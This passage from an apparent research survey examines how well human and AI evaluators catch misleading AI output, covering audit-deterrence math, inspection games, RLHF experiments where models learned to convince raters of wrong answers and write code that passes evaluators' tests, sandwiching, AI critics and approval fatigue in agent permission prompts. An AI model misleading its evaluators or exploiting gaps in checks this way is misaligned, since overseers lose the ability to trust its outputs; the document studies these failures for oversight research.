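The second row applies only to methods that can combine rules. If the lender must settle on one of the original million rules, the worst case is again 20 million. If applicants' options don't follow any measure of distance, the worst case is about 20 million in every row, which is hardly better than trying the rules one at a time.

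A roughly correct graph of what applicants can alter may be good enough. Lechner and Urner use a stricter loss, which also counts an error whenever a rejected applicant could have passed by altering something, even if that applicant deserved to pass. They bound this loss by the sum of a rule's ordinary error, the share of applicants who could game the rule according to the approximate graph, and a distance between the approximate and true graphs. The distance is the largest share of applicants, across all the rules, who could game a given rule according to one graph but not the other. If the three terms are 3%, 2% and 5%, the strategic loss is at most 10%. More labelled examples can help the lender reduce the first two terms, but the third falls only if the lender learns more about what applicants can alter.

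### When no number of examples is enough

Since d log k grows without limit as k grows, applicants with infinitely many options could make a rule impossible to learn. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen even when the rules have a VC dimension of 1, each applicant has a single numerical feature, and everyone can move the same fixed distance. Gaming can make the VC dimension infinite, and then no sample size can guarantee a small error for every possible population of applicants.

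A simplified version of their construction uses n applicants at 1⅓, 2⅓, 3⅓ and so on, each able to move by up to ⅓. Each subset of applicants has its own rule, with an offset whose decimal digits encode the subset. The rule for applicants 1 and 3 has the offset 0.101 and accepts only the points 1.101 and 3.101, which applicants 1 and 3 can reach but applicant 2 can't. Because the offsets all differ, no two rules accept the same point, so the VC dimension is 1. After gaming, though, the rules produce every pattern of verdicts on all n applicants, however large n is. Zhang and Conitzer found an unlearnable case in 2021, but in theirs the possible alterations differed between applicants.

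Learnability returns if the rules and the possible moves have enough geometric structure. Filmus and colleagues require one fixed formula that defines all the rules, with a fixed number of adjustable parameters, and another that defines who can move where. Both formulas may use arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms. Linear scores, decision trees and neural networks with common activation functions qualify, as do the usual measures of distance. The rules with hidden digits do not qualify, because no such formula can extract arbitrarily many digits of a number. The theorem also doesn't cover moves that follow an endlessly repeating pattern.

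This makes the counterexample less alarming for ordinary classifiers, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a practical sample size. For rules built from polynomials, with t parameters and l features, the bound on the VC dimension after gaming is of order t²l, times a logarithmic factor. A quadratic rule on 100 features has 5,151 parameters, so t²l is about 2.7 billion, though the number of examples actually needed may be far lower than this bound implies.

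### How much checking deters gaming

A lender can also phone an applicant's employer. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add such checks to strategic classification. In the simplest case, faking is free and an applicant's only alternative is rejection. A successful fake gains the applicant G, and detection costs them P. The lender checks a fraction q of applications at random, and a check exposes a fake with probability s. The expected payoff from faking is

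(1 − qs)G − qsP,

which is positive as long as qs is below G/(G+P). Above that threshold, gaming stops paying.

Suppose a successful fake is worth £1,000 to an applicant and being caught costs them £4,000. The threshold is 1,000/5,000, or 20%. If a check catches half of all fakes, the lender has to check more than 40% of applications. If it catches only 15%, even checking every application won't deter fakes, because the chance of being caught stays below 20%. The table gives the share of applications the lender must check at three levels of penalty.

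| Chance that a check catches a fake | P = G (threshold 50%) | P = 4G (threshold 20%) | P = 9G (threshold 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 56% | 22% | 11% |
| 50% | 100% | 40% | 20% |
| 15% | impossible | impossible | 67% |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has a similar calculation for company audits. An auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls, and notices a deficiency 80% of the time, has a 32% chance of catching any given deficiency. That is enough to deter a company that would lose four times its gain if caught, but not one that would lose only as much as it gained.

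Less detection is needed to deter faking when the applicant has an honest way to qualify. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's running example, acceptance is worth 1 and detection carries a penalty of 1, so the simple formula gives a threshold of 50%. But the applicant can also earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, while faking a statement of assets costs 0.2. Faking saves 0.4, and detection lowers the payoff by 2, from a gain of 1 to a loss of 1, so the threshold falls to 0.4/2, or 20%. The applicant fakes the statement if the detection rate is 5% and earns the credential if it is 40%.

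Because deterrence depends on a threshold, a gradual improvement in detection can cause a sudden change in behaviour. In the first section's illustration, each check has a 30% chance of catching a visible error and 20% of errors are invisible, so two checks per output catch 41% of errors and three catch 53%. If P equals G, the threshold lies between these rates, so two checks per output deter nobody, but adding a third deters everyone. If the threshold is 80% or more, no number of these checks is enough.

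Spreading a limited budget across many outputs often works best. One check on every output gives a detection rate of 24%, while three checks on a third of the outputs give about 18%. Concentrating the budget on fewer outputs works better if a check needs a minimum amount of time to find anything.

People differ in how much they would lose, so a real population has no single threshold. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a uniform rate of checking deters those with the most to lose, but that deterring the rest is usually too expensive. Some gaming can therefore remain even when the lender checks at the optimal rate. Checks also sometimes lead to honest people being accused, so welfare in their model is highest at the lowest level of checking that deters gaming. If an applicant can fake either of two features, checking one thoroughly achieves nothing unless the lender also checks the other.

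### Evaluators who can choose not to look

The threshold assumes that the lender commits to a rate of checking and applicants know it. In an inspection game, the inspector instead decides each time whether checking is worth the cost. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) sets out the standard result, in which each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs. Inspectors check at the rate that makes offenders indifferent between offending and complying, which is again G/(G+P). Offenders offend at the rate that makes inspectors indifferent between checking and not checking, which is the cost of an inspection divided by the reward for a catch. If an inspection costs 1 and a catch earns 10, people offend 10% of the time. Heavier penalties reduce how often inspectors check but leave the 10% unchanged. Cheaper inspections or larger rewards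 for catches would lower it.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, derive the same pattern for one AI model that answers questions and another that audits the answers. Stronger penalties for bad answers weaken the auditor's incentive to check, and training won't necessarily settle at the equilibrium. Human evaluators may similarly check less carefully after a long run of good outputs.

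Checks below the threshold can still be useful when gaming is repeated. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models an auditor whose detection is too weak to deter a single violation. A small guaranteed chance of an audit helps because a firm that keeps violating keeps risking detection and termination. If each violation has a 15% chance of being detected, the firm has about a 20% chance of escaping detection ten times in a row.

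### Which steps to AI evaluation are analogies

The results on sample size apply fairly directly to AI judges and reward models that learn from labelled examples. They apply only by analogy to a person who spends longer on one answer, because the theorems concern the number of training examples, not the time spent on an answer. It is also unclear what d and k would be for a human evaluator.

Treating a reworded answer as an altered application is also an analogy. The theory requires a wrong answer to stay wrong however the model presents it, but a model free to write any text could also write the correct answer, which would deserve approval. Evaluators also usually see only the finished answer, which resembles the harder rows of Shao and colleagues' table. The number of possible texts is manageable in the formula because only its logarithm matters. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there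 are 50,000^500 possible texts of 500 tokens, and the logarithm of that number is only about 5,400. With d = 10 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives about 1.1 million examples, which is large but feasible.

Deterrence is an even looser analogy. A loan applicant weighs a gain against a risk, whereas training makes some of a model's behaviours more likely and others less. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" only in that sense. Once training has ended, checks can still catch bad outputs, but they deter a model only if it takes them into account when it answers. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested this by describing an audit policy to language models and letting them choose between truthful and distorted reports. When the researchers listed the expected payoff of each report, the models nearly always chose the one with the highest payoff. When the models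 had to work out the payoffs from the policy, they chose the truthful report much less often, even where it had the highest payoff.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models against a reward model and audited a random share of the responses, varying the audit rate within one experiment. An audited response received a score from stronger reward models, minus a fine if the original score had been too generous. With the expected fine held constant, raising the audit rate from 2% to 20% raised the models' win rate with independent AI judges by about four points, and rare severe audits were barely better than none. This contradicts the simple theory, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime, that only the expected fine matters and rare severe audits should therefore work as well as frequent mild ones. One likely reason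 is that a model in training learns from the penalties it actually receives, and rare audits supply few of them.

The threshold formula also treats s as fixed. For an evaluator who checks an output, s is one minus the false positive rate, and training raised that rate in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Checks that were above the threshold when training began could therefore fall below it by the end, even if the evaluators worked just as hard.

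## Experiments on evaluators' time

The simplest way to put more effort into a judgment is to spend longer on it, but few experiments show how this affects judgments of misleading output. In the best-known one, researchers measured how often people accepted wrong answers before and after a model was trained to win raters' approval, but they kept the time limits fixed. Researchers who study AI advice have varied the time available or made people slow down, but in most of these studies the advice was simply wrong and didn't come from a model trained to persuade.

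### A model trained to please its raters

In 2024, Wen and colleagues used two small models that are now outdated, each with about seven billion parameters. A version of Llama 2 answered questions about long passages, and a version of DeepSeek-Coder worked on programming problems. The training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is still relevant. Developers adjust the model until it does well on an automatic score that approximates human ratings. The model can raise its score by being right more often or by doing anything else the score rewards.

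Wen and colleagues built two scores for the reading task, one to imitate people's judgments of answers and arguments about similar passages, and the other to imitate the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models. For programming, they had too few human ratings to imitate, so they used the two-test reward described earlier. Its correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between one evaluator's verdicts and another's.

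The human test took about 150 hours of work. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each reading question. Ten students of computing and electronic engineering had ten minutes for each program. These were fairly good evaluators, since the researchers had dropped candidates who, during a trial phase, were careless or agreed blindly with the model. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether an output came from the original model or the trained one, and none of them judged the same question twice.

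The false positive rates below cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they compare like with like.

| Task and training score | Before training | After training | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points (59%) |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points (50%) |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points (62%) |

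Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points while correctness barely changed. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes with the trained model, so a few gullible people don't explain the result.

On the reading task, evaluators accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers after training, more than the half they would have accepted by guessing at random. If all wrong answers were equally convincing, a majority vote of eleven independent evaluators would accept 85% of them after training, compared with 27% before.

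### What the evaluators' effort achieved

Lower effort doesn't explain why the evaluators did worse on the trained model's output. They spent an average of 558 seconds on each of its programs, compared with 540 on the original model's, and wrote slightly more tests, and more varied ones. On reading questions, they used the full three minutes for both models. But we can learn little from these figures about what more time would have done. Both programming averages are close to the 600-second limit, so evaluators who noticed that a program was harder to judge had almost no room to spend longer on it.

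Training the model also changed how evaluators spent their effort. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, which made them hard to read. Evaluators instead relied on running tests, which the training had rewarded the model for passing. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests and the trained model's passed only 26.8%. Evaluators could easily find the mistake in the original model's program because it was in a clearly separate function, but the trained model's program passed every test they wrote.

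More careful ratings during training didn't prevent misleading arguments. The people whose judgments went into the first reading score had no time limit and were told to do their best, yet the false positive rate rose by nearly the same amount as with the Chatbot Arena score. That score came from members of the public, who Wen and colleagues suggest may spend only about a minute on a comparison.

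That similarity is limited evidence about the effect of time, because the two scores also differed in the number of examples behind them (8,525 and 38,716), the form of the ratings and their subject matter. An automatic score also makes its own mistakes when it imitates people, and a model in training can exploit them. Untimed ratings weren't enough to keep the model honest here, but the experiment didn't test whether people with unlimited time would have believed the arguments, since everyone in the final test had three minutes.

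A correct training signal did help. In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only for choosing the right answer, or for passing all of a problem's tests (34 on average). Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imitation scores. On the reading task, this was partly because training rewarded the answer and ignored the explanation. The model's arguments were poor, so evaluators often chose "unsure", which didn't count as acceptance. They hadn't become better at spotting errors. If effort is fixed, this suggests putting more of it into getting the training signal right and less into checking the finished model. But a true correctness signal exists only where somebody already knows the answers or can test for them.

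The study makes before-and-after comparisons, each at a single time limit, so it doesn't show how resistance to manipulation changes as evaluators get more time. The ten-minute programming task can't be compared with the three-minute reading task for this purpose, because the task, the evaluators and their tools were all different. Three minutes is well short of the quarter of an hour that reading a whole passage takes, and far less than the half-hour with web access that other researchers have given non-experts on hard questions. A few more minutes might therefore have exposed many of the invented quotations.

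### Changing how long people have

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, varied the time directly. They were interested in anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees, which in their experiments was an AI's prediction. Their model treats a person choosing between two answers as multiplying three sets of odds:

final odds = (odds from the evidence)^α × (odds from the AI's answer)^β × (prior odds)^γ.

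A perfectly rational person has all three exponents equal to 1, while an anchored person has β above 1. Suppose the evidence favours the right answer by 3 to 1, the AI's answer should count 2 to 1 in favour of the wrong one, and the person has no prior leaning. With β = 1, the final odds of the right answer are 3/2 and the person chooses it, but with β = 2 the odds fall to 3/4 and the person chooses the AI's wrong answer.

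More time may help because people start from the AI's answer and move away from it step by step, stopping early because each step takes effort. In an experiment with online workers, Rastogi and colleagues found that people given more time per decision moved further from the AI's prediction when they needed to.

Giving people more time for every prediction would waste much of it on correct ones. In a second experiment, people therefore got more time when the AI had low confidence. People who were shown that confidence were better at rejecting the AI's wrong, low-confidence predictions, but overall performance was about the same as under the other ways of allocating time. This policy also looks vulnerable to manipulation, because wrong, high-confidence outputs would get the least scrutiny, and a model trained for approval might well learn to produce them.

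*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) used timers that put people under pressure without cutting them off. Participants chose medicines for fictional aliens by working through a list of logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some people saw the recommendation along with the puzzle, while others had to answer first and could then revise their answer. In the first experiment, 159 people across all conditions alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers.

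| When the advice appeared | No timers: time per puzzle | No timers: bad advice followed | Timers: time per puzzle | Timers: bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the puzzle | 48 seconds | 51% | 39 seconds | 56% |
| After a first answer | 65 seconds | 37% | 56 seconds | 42% |

"Bad advice" here includes the inferior medicines, so these aren't quite false positive rates. The apparent effect of the timers could be due to chance, as each percentage has a standard error of four or five points.

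The result was weak because people who had worked against the clock kept working quickly after the timers were gone. Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 316 people, each of whom had timers either throughout or not at all. In this experiment, time pressure made people follow significantly more of the bad advice that appeared with the puzzle. Evaluators trained to hurry may not become careful again when their organisation lifts the deadline, at least not straight away.

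The order of work may matter more than the number of seconds. In the table, removing the timers added nine seconds and coincided with a five-point drop in how often people followed bad advice, while making people answer first added 17 seconds and coincided with a 14-point drop. This comparison is suggestive at best, because in the second experiment the two formats differed significantly only under time pressure.

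### Making people think before they accept

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the advice is a cognitive forcing function, a design that interrupts a quick judgment so that the person has to think. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three such designs. Its 199 participants looked at photos of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations, but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of cases. One design made people wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, another made them answer first, and the third showed the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

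When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people using an ordinary display followed it in 64% of their choices. Forcing reduced this to 48% and raised the share of correct choices from 8% to 27%. But people without AI got 49% of the same questions right, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so either the 30-second wait worked about as well as the more elaborate designs or the experiment was too small to detect a difference.

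Across all questions, people identified the right ingredient about as often with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on the rest from about 72% to 67%. Some of the extra resistance to bad advice therefore seems to have been a general reluctance to accept advice, which is the strictness problem again.

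People also disliked the designs that forced them to think, and rated them as more complex. When the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they trusted and preferred least. Only people who enjoy effortful thinking improved significantly in those cases when the researchers counted the whole task, including the replacement. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies the same approach to AI-assisted writing, warns that too much friction can add to mental load and lower performance. So even if longer forced delays kept reducing errors in the laboratory, users might not tolerate them.

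A more recent experiment used a harder and more realistic task. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users report illegal content, and a report has to explain why the content is illegal. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people in Germany to go through a social media feed with two illegal posts and choose the provision of German law that each one broke. A third had no AI help, a third saw a single suggested provision with a short rationale, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. In both groups with AI help, the AI was right about one of the illegal posts and wrong about the other.

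When the AI was wrong, 74.0% of people given the arguments for and against still chose the correct provision, compared with 46.0% of those given a single suggestion. The first group did so even though the researchers had given the wrong provision the stronger supporting arguments.

On posts where the AI was right, the median decision took 236 seconds with arguments on both sides and 204 with one suggestion, a 16% difference that was only just statistically significant. Accuracy on those posts was 82.0% with arguments on both sides and 86.7% with one suggestion. That gap could be chance, but it could also be a real loss. If all four accuracy figures are right, the slower format produces more correct reports as long as the AI is right less than about 86% of the time. Above that, the small loss on the many good suggestions outweighs the large gain on the few bad ones, although a platform might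 still prefer the slower format if errors do serious harm.

The benefit of the slower format depended on the type of error. Sekwenz and colleagues tested suggestions that were near misses (incitement to crime when the right provision was incitement to hatred), overly broad (such as insult) or irrelevant to the post (such as data forgery). The slower format helped most with near misses, multiplying the odds of a correct choice by about 11. For irrelevant provisions, their regression implies a factor of about 0.8, or no benefit. People spotted those errors more easily anyway, so there was less harm to undo. These results are fairly encouraging for resisting manipulation, since a misleading output is more likely to resemble a near miss than an obviously wrong suggestion.

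Still, the 28-point gain can't be attributed to the 32 seconds alone, because the format also removed the preselected answer and supplied counterarguments, either of which might have helped without any extra time. A group with a single suggestion and an enforced 32-second wait would have separated the effect of time from the others. As in the alien and meal experiments, nobody had trained the AI against these evaluators. Experiments on deliberation about news headlines come closer to real deception, though they test shorter texts.

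### How much attention people give in ordinary use

Participants in experiments know they are being studied, and they usually judge a few dozen items at most. Evaluators who work for longer may look less closely. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people rated answers from several language models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface features such as fluency and structure, and let well-written wrong answers pass. The researchers changed both the tasks and the rating forms between rounds, so tiredness is only one possible explanation.

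The largest body of data on everyday checking comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask its user for permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

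Experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this share rises with experience, according to an earlier Anthropic study reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Interruptions also rise, from 5% of turns to about 9%, according to the same study, reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Experienced users may stop checking each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something looks wrong. Anthropic offers another explanation for part of the trend. Claude Code then asked for approval of every action by default, and people who had got to know the product may just have been changing a setting they disliked.

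An approval rate can't show how well people are checking. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, and a reviewer who never looked would approve 100%. A rate of 97% could therefore come from reviewers who take great care, reviewers who take none, or reviewers who reject harmless commands as a matter of taste. Similarly, the higher rejection rate for plans may mean that people read plans more closely or that plans contain more to disagree with. To measure the false positive rate, someone has to plant requests known to be bad.

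Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it was measuring. At some point in each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for people who had already seen 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

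These numbers call for some caution. Anthropic published them to justify making that automated check the default in place of permission requests, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, where a deleted file would have mattered to them. People who reached 50 requests may also have differed from those who didn't, perhaps because they clicked faster from the start. Even so, a fall from 17% to 5% is what one would expect if each new request gets less attention than the last, in which case asking for approval more often doesn't lead to more checking.

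The planted commands were also obviously dangerous, so the study measured attention, not resistance to manipulation. It does show how a small manipulation effect could be misleading. Since 86.4% of these commands already got through, even a perfect disguise could raise the false positive rate by only 13.6 points, less than any of the rises Wen and colleagues measured among people who were trying hard.

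## Experiments on expertise and assistance, known as sandwiching

Extra time doesn't help evaluators much if they don't know enough to recognise a mistake. An organisation can hire experts, but they are scarce and expensive, and even they may already be unable to judge some AI outputs. Researchers have therefore tested whether non-experts can judge as well as experts if they get help, usually from an AI. This help reveals errors that people miss on their own, including errors meant to mislead them. But it can also make people more confident in an AI they can't check, and in the best-known experiment much of the gain could have come from participants trusting the AI whenever they didn't know the answer.

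### The design and its first test

In a sandwiching experiment, the AI's ability lies between the non-experts' and the experts'. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the AI by any method except consulting the experts or anything the experts have written. When they are satisfied, the experts check the results. Cotra, who proposed the design in 2021, gave the example of people without medical training trying to get sound medical advice from a language model that has learned from both good research and nonsense. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with an AI that knew more than any human, except that the experts can still identify their mistakes.

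Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran the first test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). To simplify the design, they let people chat with the model but not retrain it, and used answer keys in place of experts. Five people answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of practice exams from school to professional level. Another five answered questions about short stories from the QuALITY dataset. Each story was about 5,000 words long and would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes. Everyone answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it.

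| | Exam questions | Stories, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The model's help closed slightly more than half of the gap between an unaided person and the experts. People also found sensible ways to check the model's answers. On the stories, they asked for a quotation containing the answer, then searched the text for that quotation. On the exam questions, they asked about each option separately and cleared the conversation each time so that an earlier mistake couldn't influence later answers.

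The experiment was small, and the participants learned the correct answer after every question, which real evaluators can't do. The participants were also overconfident. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, the group's combined verdict had the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those verdicts were right. Bowman and colleagues saw people accept plausible but false claims because they couldn't check them.

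### How much of the gain was deference

A person can outscore both the model and their own unaided result without evaluating anything, by answering the questions they know and accepting the model's answers to the rest. Recchia and colleagues suspected that this had happened on the exam questions. In the transcripts, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. The gap was larger in a replication with a stronger model. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so this doesn't show that questioning the model did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

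Some arithmetic supports their suspicion. An unaided score of 57.2% on questions with four options is what we would expect from someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest. If that person accepted the model's answer whenever they would have guessed, and the model was right on 57.2% of those questions, the pair would score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 76%.

The actual score was 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, because the model was probably worse on questions that people found hard, while people sometimes got better answers from it than a single direct question would. But deference alone could explain the whole gain. For the stories, the same calculation gives 72%, about five points below the actual score. Some of the gain there probably came from people checking the model's quotations against the text.

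The difference matters more now than in 2022, when the model in the experiment had 52 billion parameters and scored well below experts. Current models outperform experts on many questions of this kind, so those questions no longer provide the more capable group that sandwiching requires. Researchers have to look for harder tasks, deliberately use an older model, or plant errors whose location they know.

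A stronger model also leaves less for the person to contribute. Someone who answers the questions they know and defers to the model on the rest adds nothing once the model knows everything they do. Recchia and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The pair tended to do better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

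### Half an hour of searching as a substitute for expertise

GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that Rein and colleagues published in 2023, gives some evidence of how far time can replace expertise. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions and tried to make them impossible to answer with a web search. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that highly skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access spent over 30 minutes on each question on average and got 34% right, compared with 25% expected from guessing. People who had a PhD in the field, or were working towards one, got 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they identified in retrospect.

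After the same correction for guessing as before, the non-experts knew or found the answer to about 12% of the questions and the experts to about 53%. This compares different groups, each working at its own pace, so it doesn't show how much another half-hour would have helped. The non-experts may have reached a low plateau, or they may not have worked long enough for extra time to start helping. Someone who has never studied quantum mechanics could need months to reach that point.

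GPQA selected for questions that are hard to answer by searching, so it probably understates how much extra time helps on other questions. Recchia and colleagues asked ten people to research questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, for about 20 minutes each without AI. The questions had two options and were screened only to make sure they couldn't be found online word for word. The participants got 73% right, while the first guesses of participants in a related experiment were right 55% of the time. Where the relevant facts are online and a beginner can understand them, 20 minutes of searching seems to make up for a good part of the missing expertise.

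The GPQA figures are also weak evidence about manipulation, because nobody was trying to persuade these people of anything. The difficulty of a question doesn't determine whether a wrong answer to it is honest or deceptive. The first section's question about open-access journals was easy for anyone who had read the passage, yet the fabricated statistics fooled the evaluator. An evaluator who could never solve a chemistry problem, on the other hand, may notice that a cited source doesn't exist. GPQA measures how often people can find the answer themselves, which limits how often they can catch a bad output that way, but it doesn't measure the effect of manipulation.

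### What AI critiques find

An AI can also help by writing critiques, short comments that each point to a possible flaw. The evaluator can then check a specific claim instead of searching the whole output. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave people summaries of texts of up to roughly 3,000 words and asked them to list every flaw they could find. Half the time, people also saw eight critiques written by a model. Some of the summaries were deliberately misleading, written to contain a flaw that was hard to detect.

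The critiques raised the share of hidden flaws that people found from 27% to 45%, though people still missed more than half. The critiques barely changed how long people took. This is valuable evidence because few experiments test whether assistance helps people evaluate outputs designed to deceive.

People's listed flaws were valid about as often with help (71%) as without it (73%), so they weren't accepting critiques indiscriminately. But since they listed more flaws with help, they also listed more false ones. Judging from the averages, false flaws rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, and valid ones from about 0.62 to 0.96. Most of the additional flaws were minor. An evaluator who rejects an output over any flaw would therefore become considerably stricter with this kind of help, and Saunders and colleagues found that people gave lower ratings when they had it.

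McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to computer code. They trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out errors in programs. Contractors had inserted subtle bugs into many of these programs and checked that an earlier critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. The human reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and could run the code and consult manuals. They spent a median of about 50 minutes per review, five times as long as Wen and colleagues allowed their evaluators, but caught substantially fewer bugs than either CriticGPT or an ordinary version of ChatGPT.

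CriticGPT also reports bugs that don't exist. Its developers could make it write longer or shorter critiques, and the longer ones included more real bugs and more imaginary ones, so changing the length mostly changes how strict the model is. When reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted the bad ones, their reviews were about as thorough as the model's own but contained fewer false claims. They therefore separated real bugs from imaginary ones better than the model did alone. It is less clear whether they did this better than unaided reviewers, because the assisted reviews were more thorough but also contained more false claims.

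The same study examined answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem with an answer, a second rater reviewed it with the critique and lowered the rating substantially 24% of the time. When second raters reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. This fourfold difference overstates how much critiques improve a person's judgment, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and some raters may have believed a false criticism. The result does suggest that a critic is a good way to choose which outputs to review again.

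Critiques mainly require computation, plus the time needed to dismiss false alarms. McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and kept the best. They also estimated that a model without CriticGPT's special training would need about 30 times as much initial training to match its detection rate. The programs were short, though, and a bug spread across many files would be harder to describe in a comment.

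A critic also helps only with the flaws it puts into words. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could explain the flaw, and found no clear sign that the gap was smaller in larger models. They didn't know whether critiques would keep up if the writer and the critic were both trained with reinforcement learning. In the terms of the first section, a critique can expose errors that are invisible to the evaluator, but errors that both the evaluator and the critic miss still set a ceiling.

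### Experts checking an AI judge

Experts can overlook errors too, even when told to look for mistakes. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate 12 educational videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts first rated every video on their own. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each score, and could change their own. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones that were at least two points off. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention the planted errors.

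On average, experts disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted errors in the analysis and with 10% of the scores that the AI had got roughly right. If we count every other response as acceptance, the false positive rate was 56% and recall was 90%, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. That is only slightly better than Ana, Ben and Chloe in the first section's example. Experts caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. They were somewhat better at spotting undeserved praise (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%).

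At these rates, checking can produce more wrong verdicts than it prevents. If the AI judge is right 95% of the time, experts who reject 10% of its correct scores and 44% of its wrong ones reach the right verdict in about 88% of cases, compared with 95% for someone who accepts every score. The two approaches are equally accurate when the AI is right about 81% of the time. Above that, checking is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong score does more harm than rejecting a correct one, or if a rejection leads to a more careful review instead of a final decision.

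Dong and colleagues also found that experts rarely changed their own ratings. They revised 21% of them after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct AI score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a problem without acting on it. But an expert who gave a video a 4, saw the AI's planted 1 and kept the 4 was right to do so. Only 17% of the revisions on planted errors moved towards the wrong score, about 11 out of 312 ratings. The unchanged ratings would be worrying in a system that uses the AI's score unless an expert overrides it, because an error the expert noticed but didn't act on would stand.

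Rating the videos beforehand probably protected the experts, much as answering first did in the experiments on AI advice. It may also have made them slow to accept good advice. On the scores the researchers hadn't altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's comments. Some of that improvement could be due to practice, because no comparison group rated the videos twice without AI. The researcher who settled the correct scores had also seen the AI's comments, and against standards based only on the experts' own ratings, the improvement was 0.05 to 0.10 points.

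### Evaluators who defer to the AI

Evaluators often see the AI's answer before they check it, and they usually know that it tends to be right. Recchia and colleagues studied this situation in two experiments, again using two-option questions about law, medicine or surgery, and Lojban. The AI answered 75% of the questions correctly, and participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

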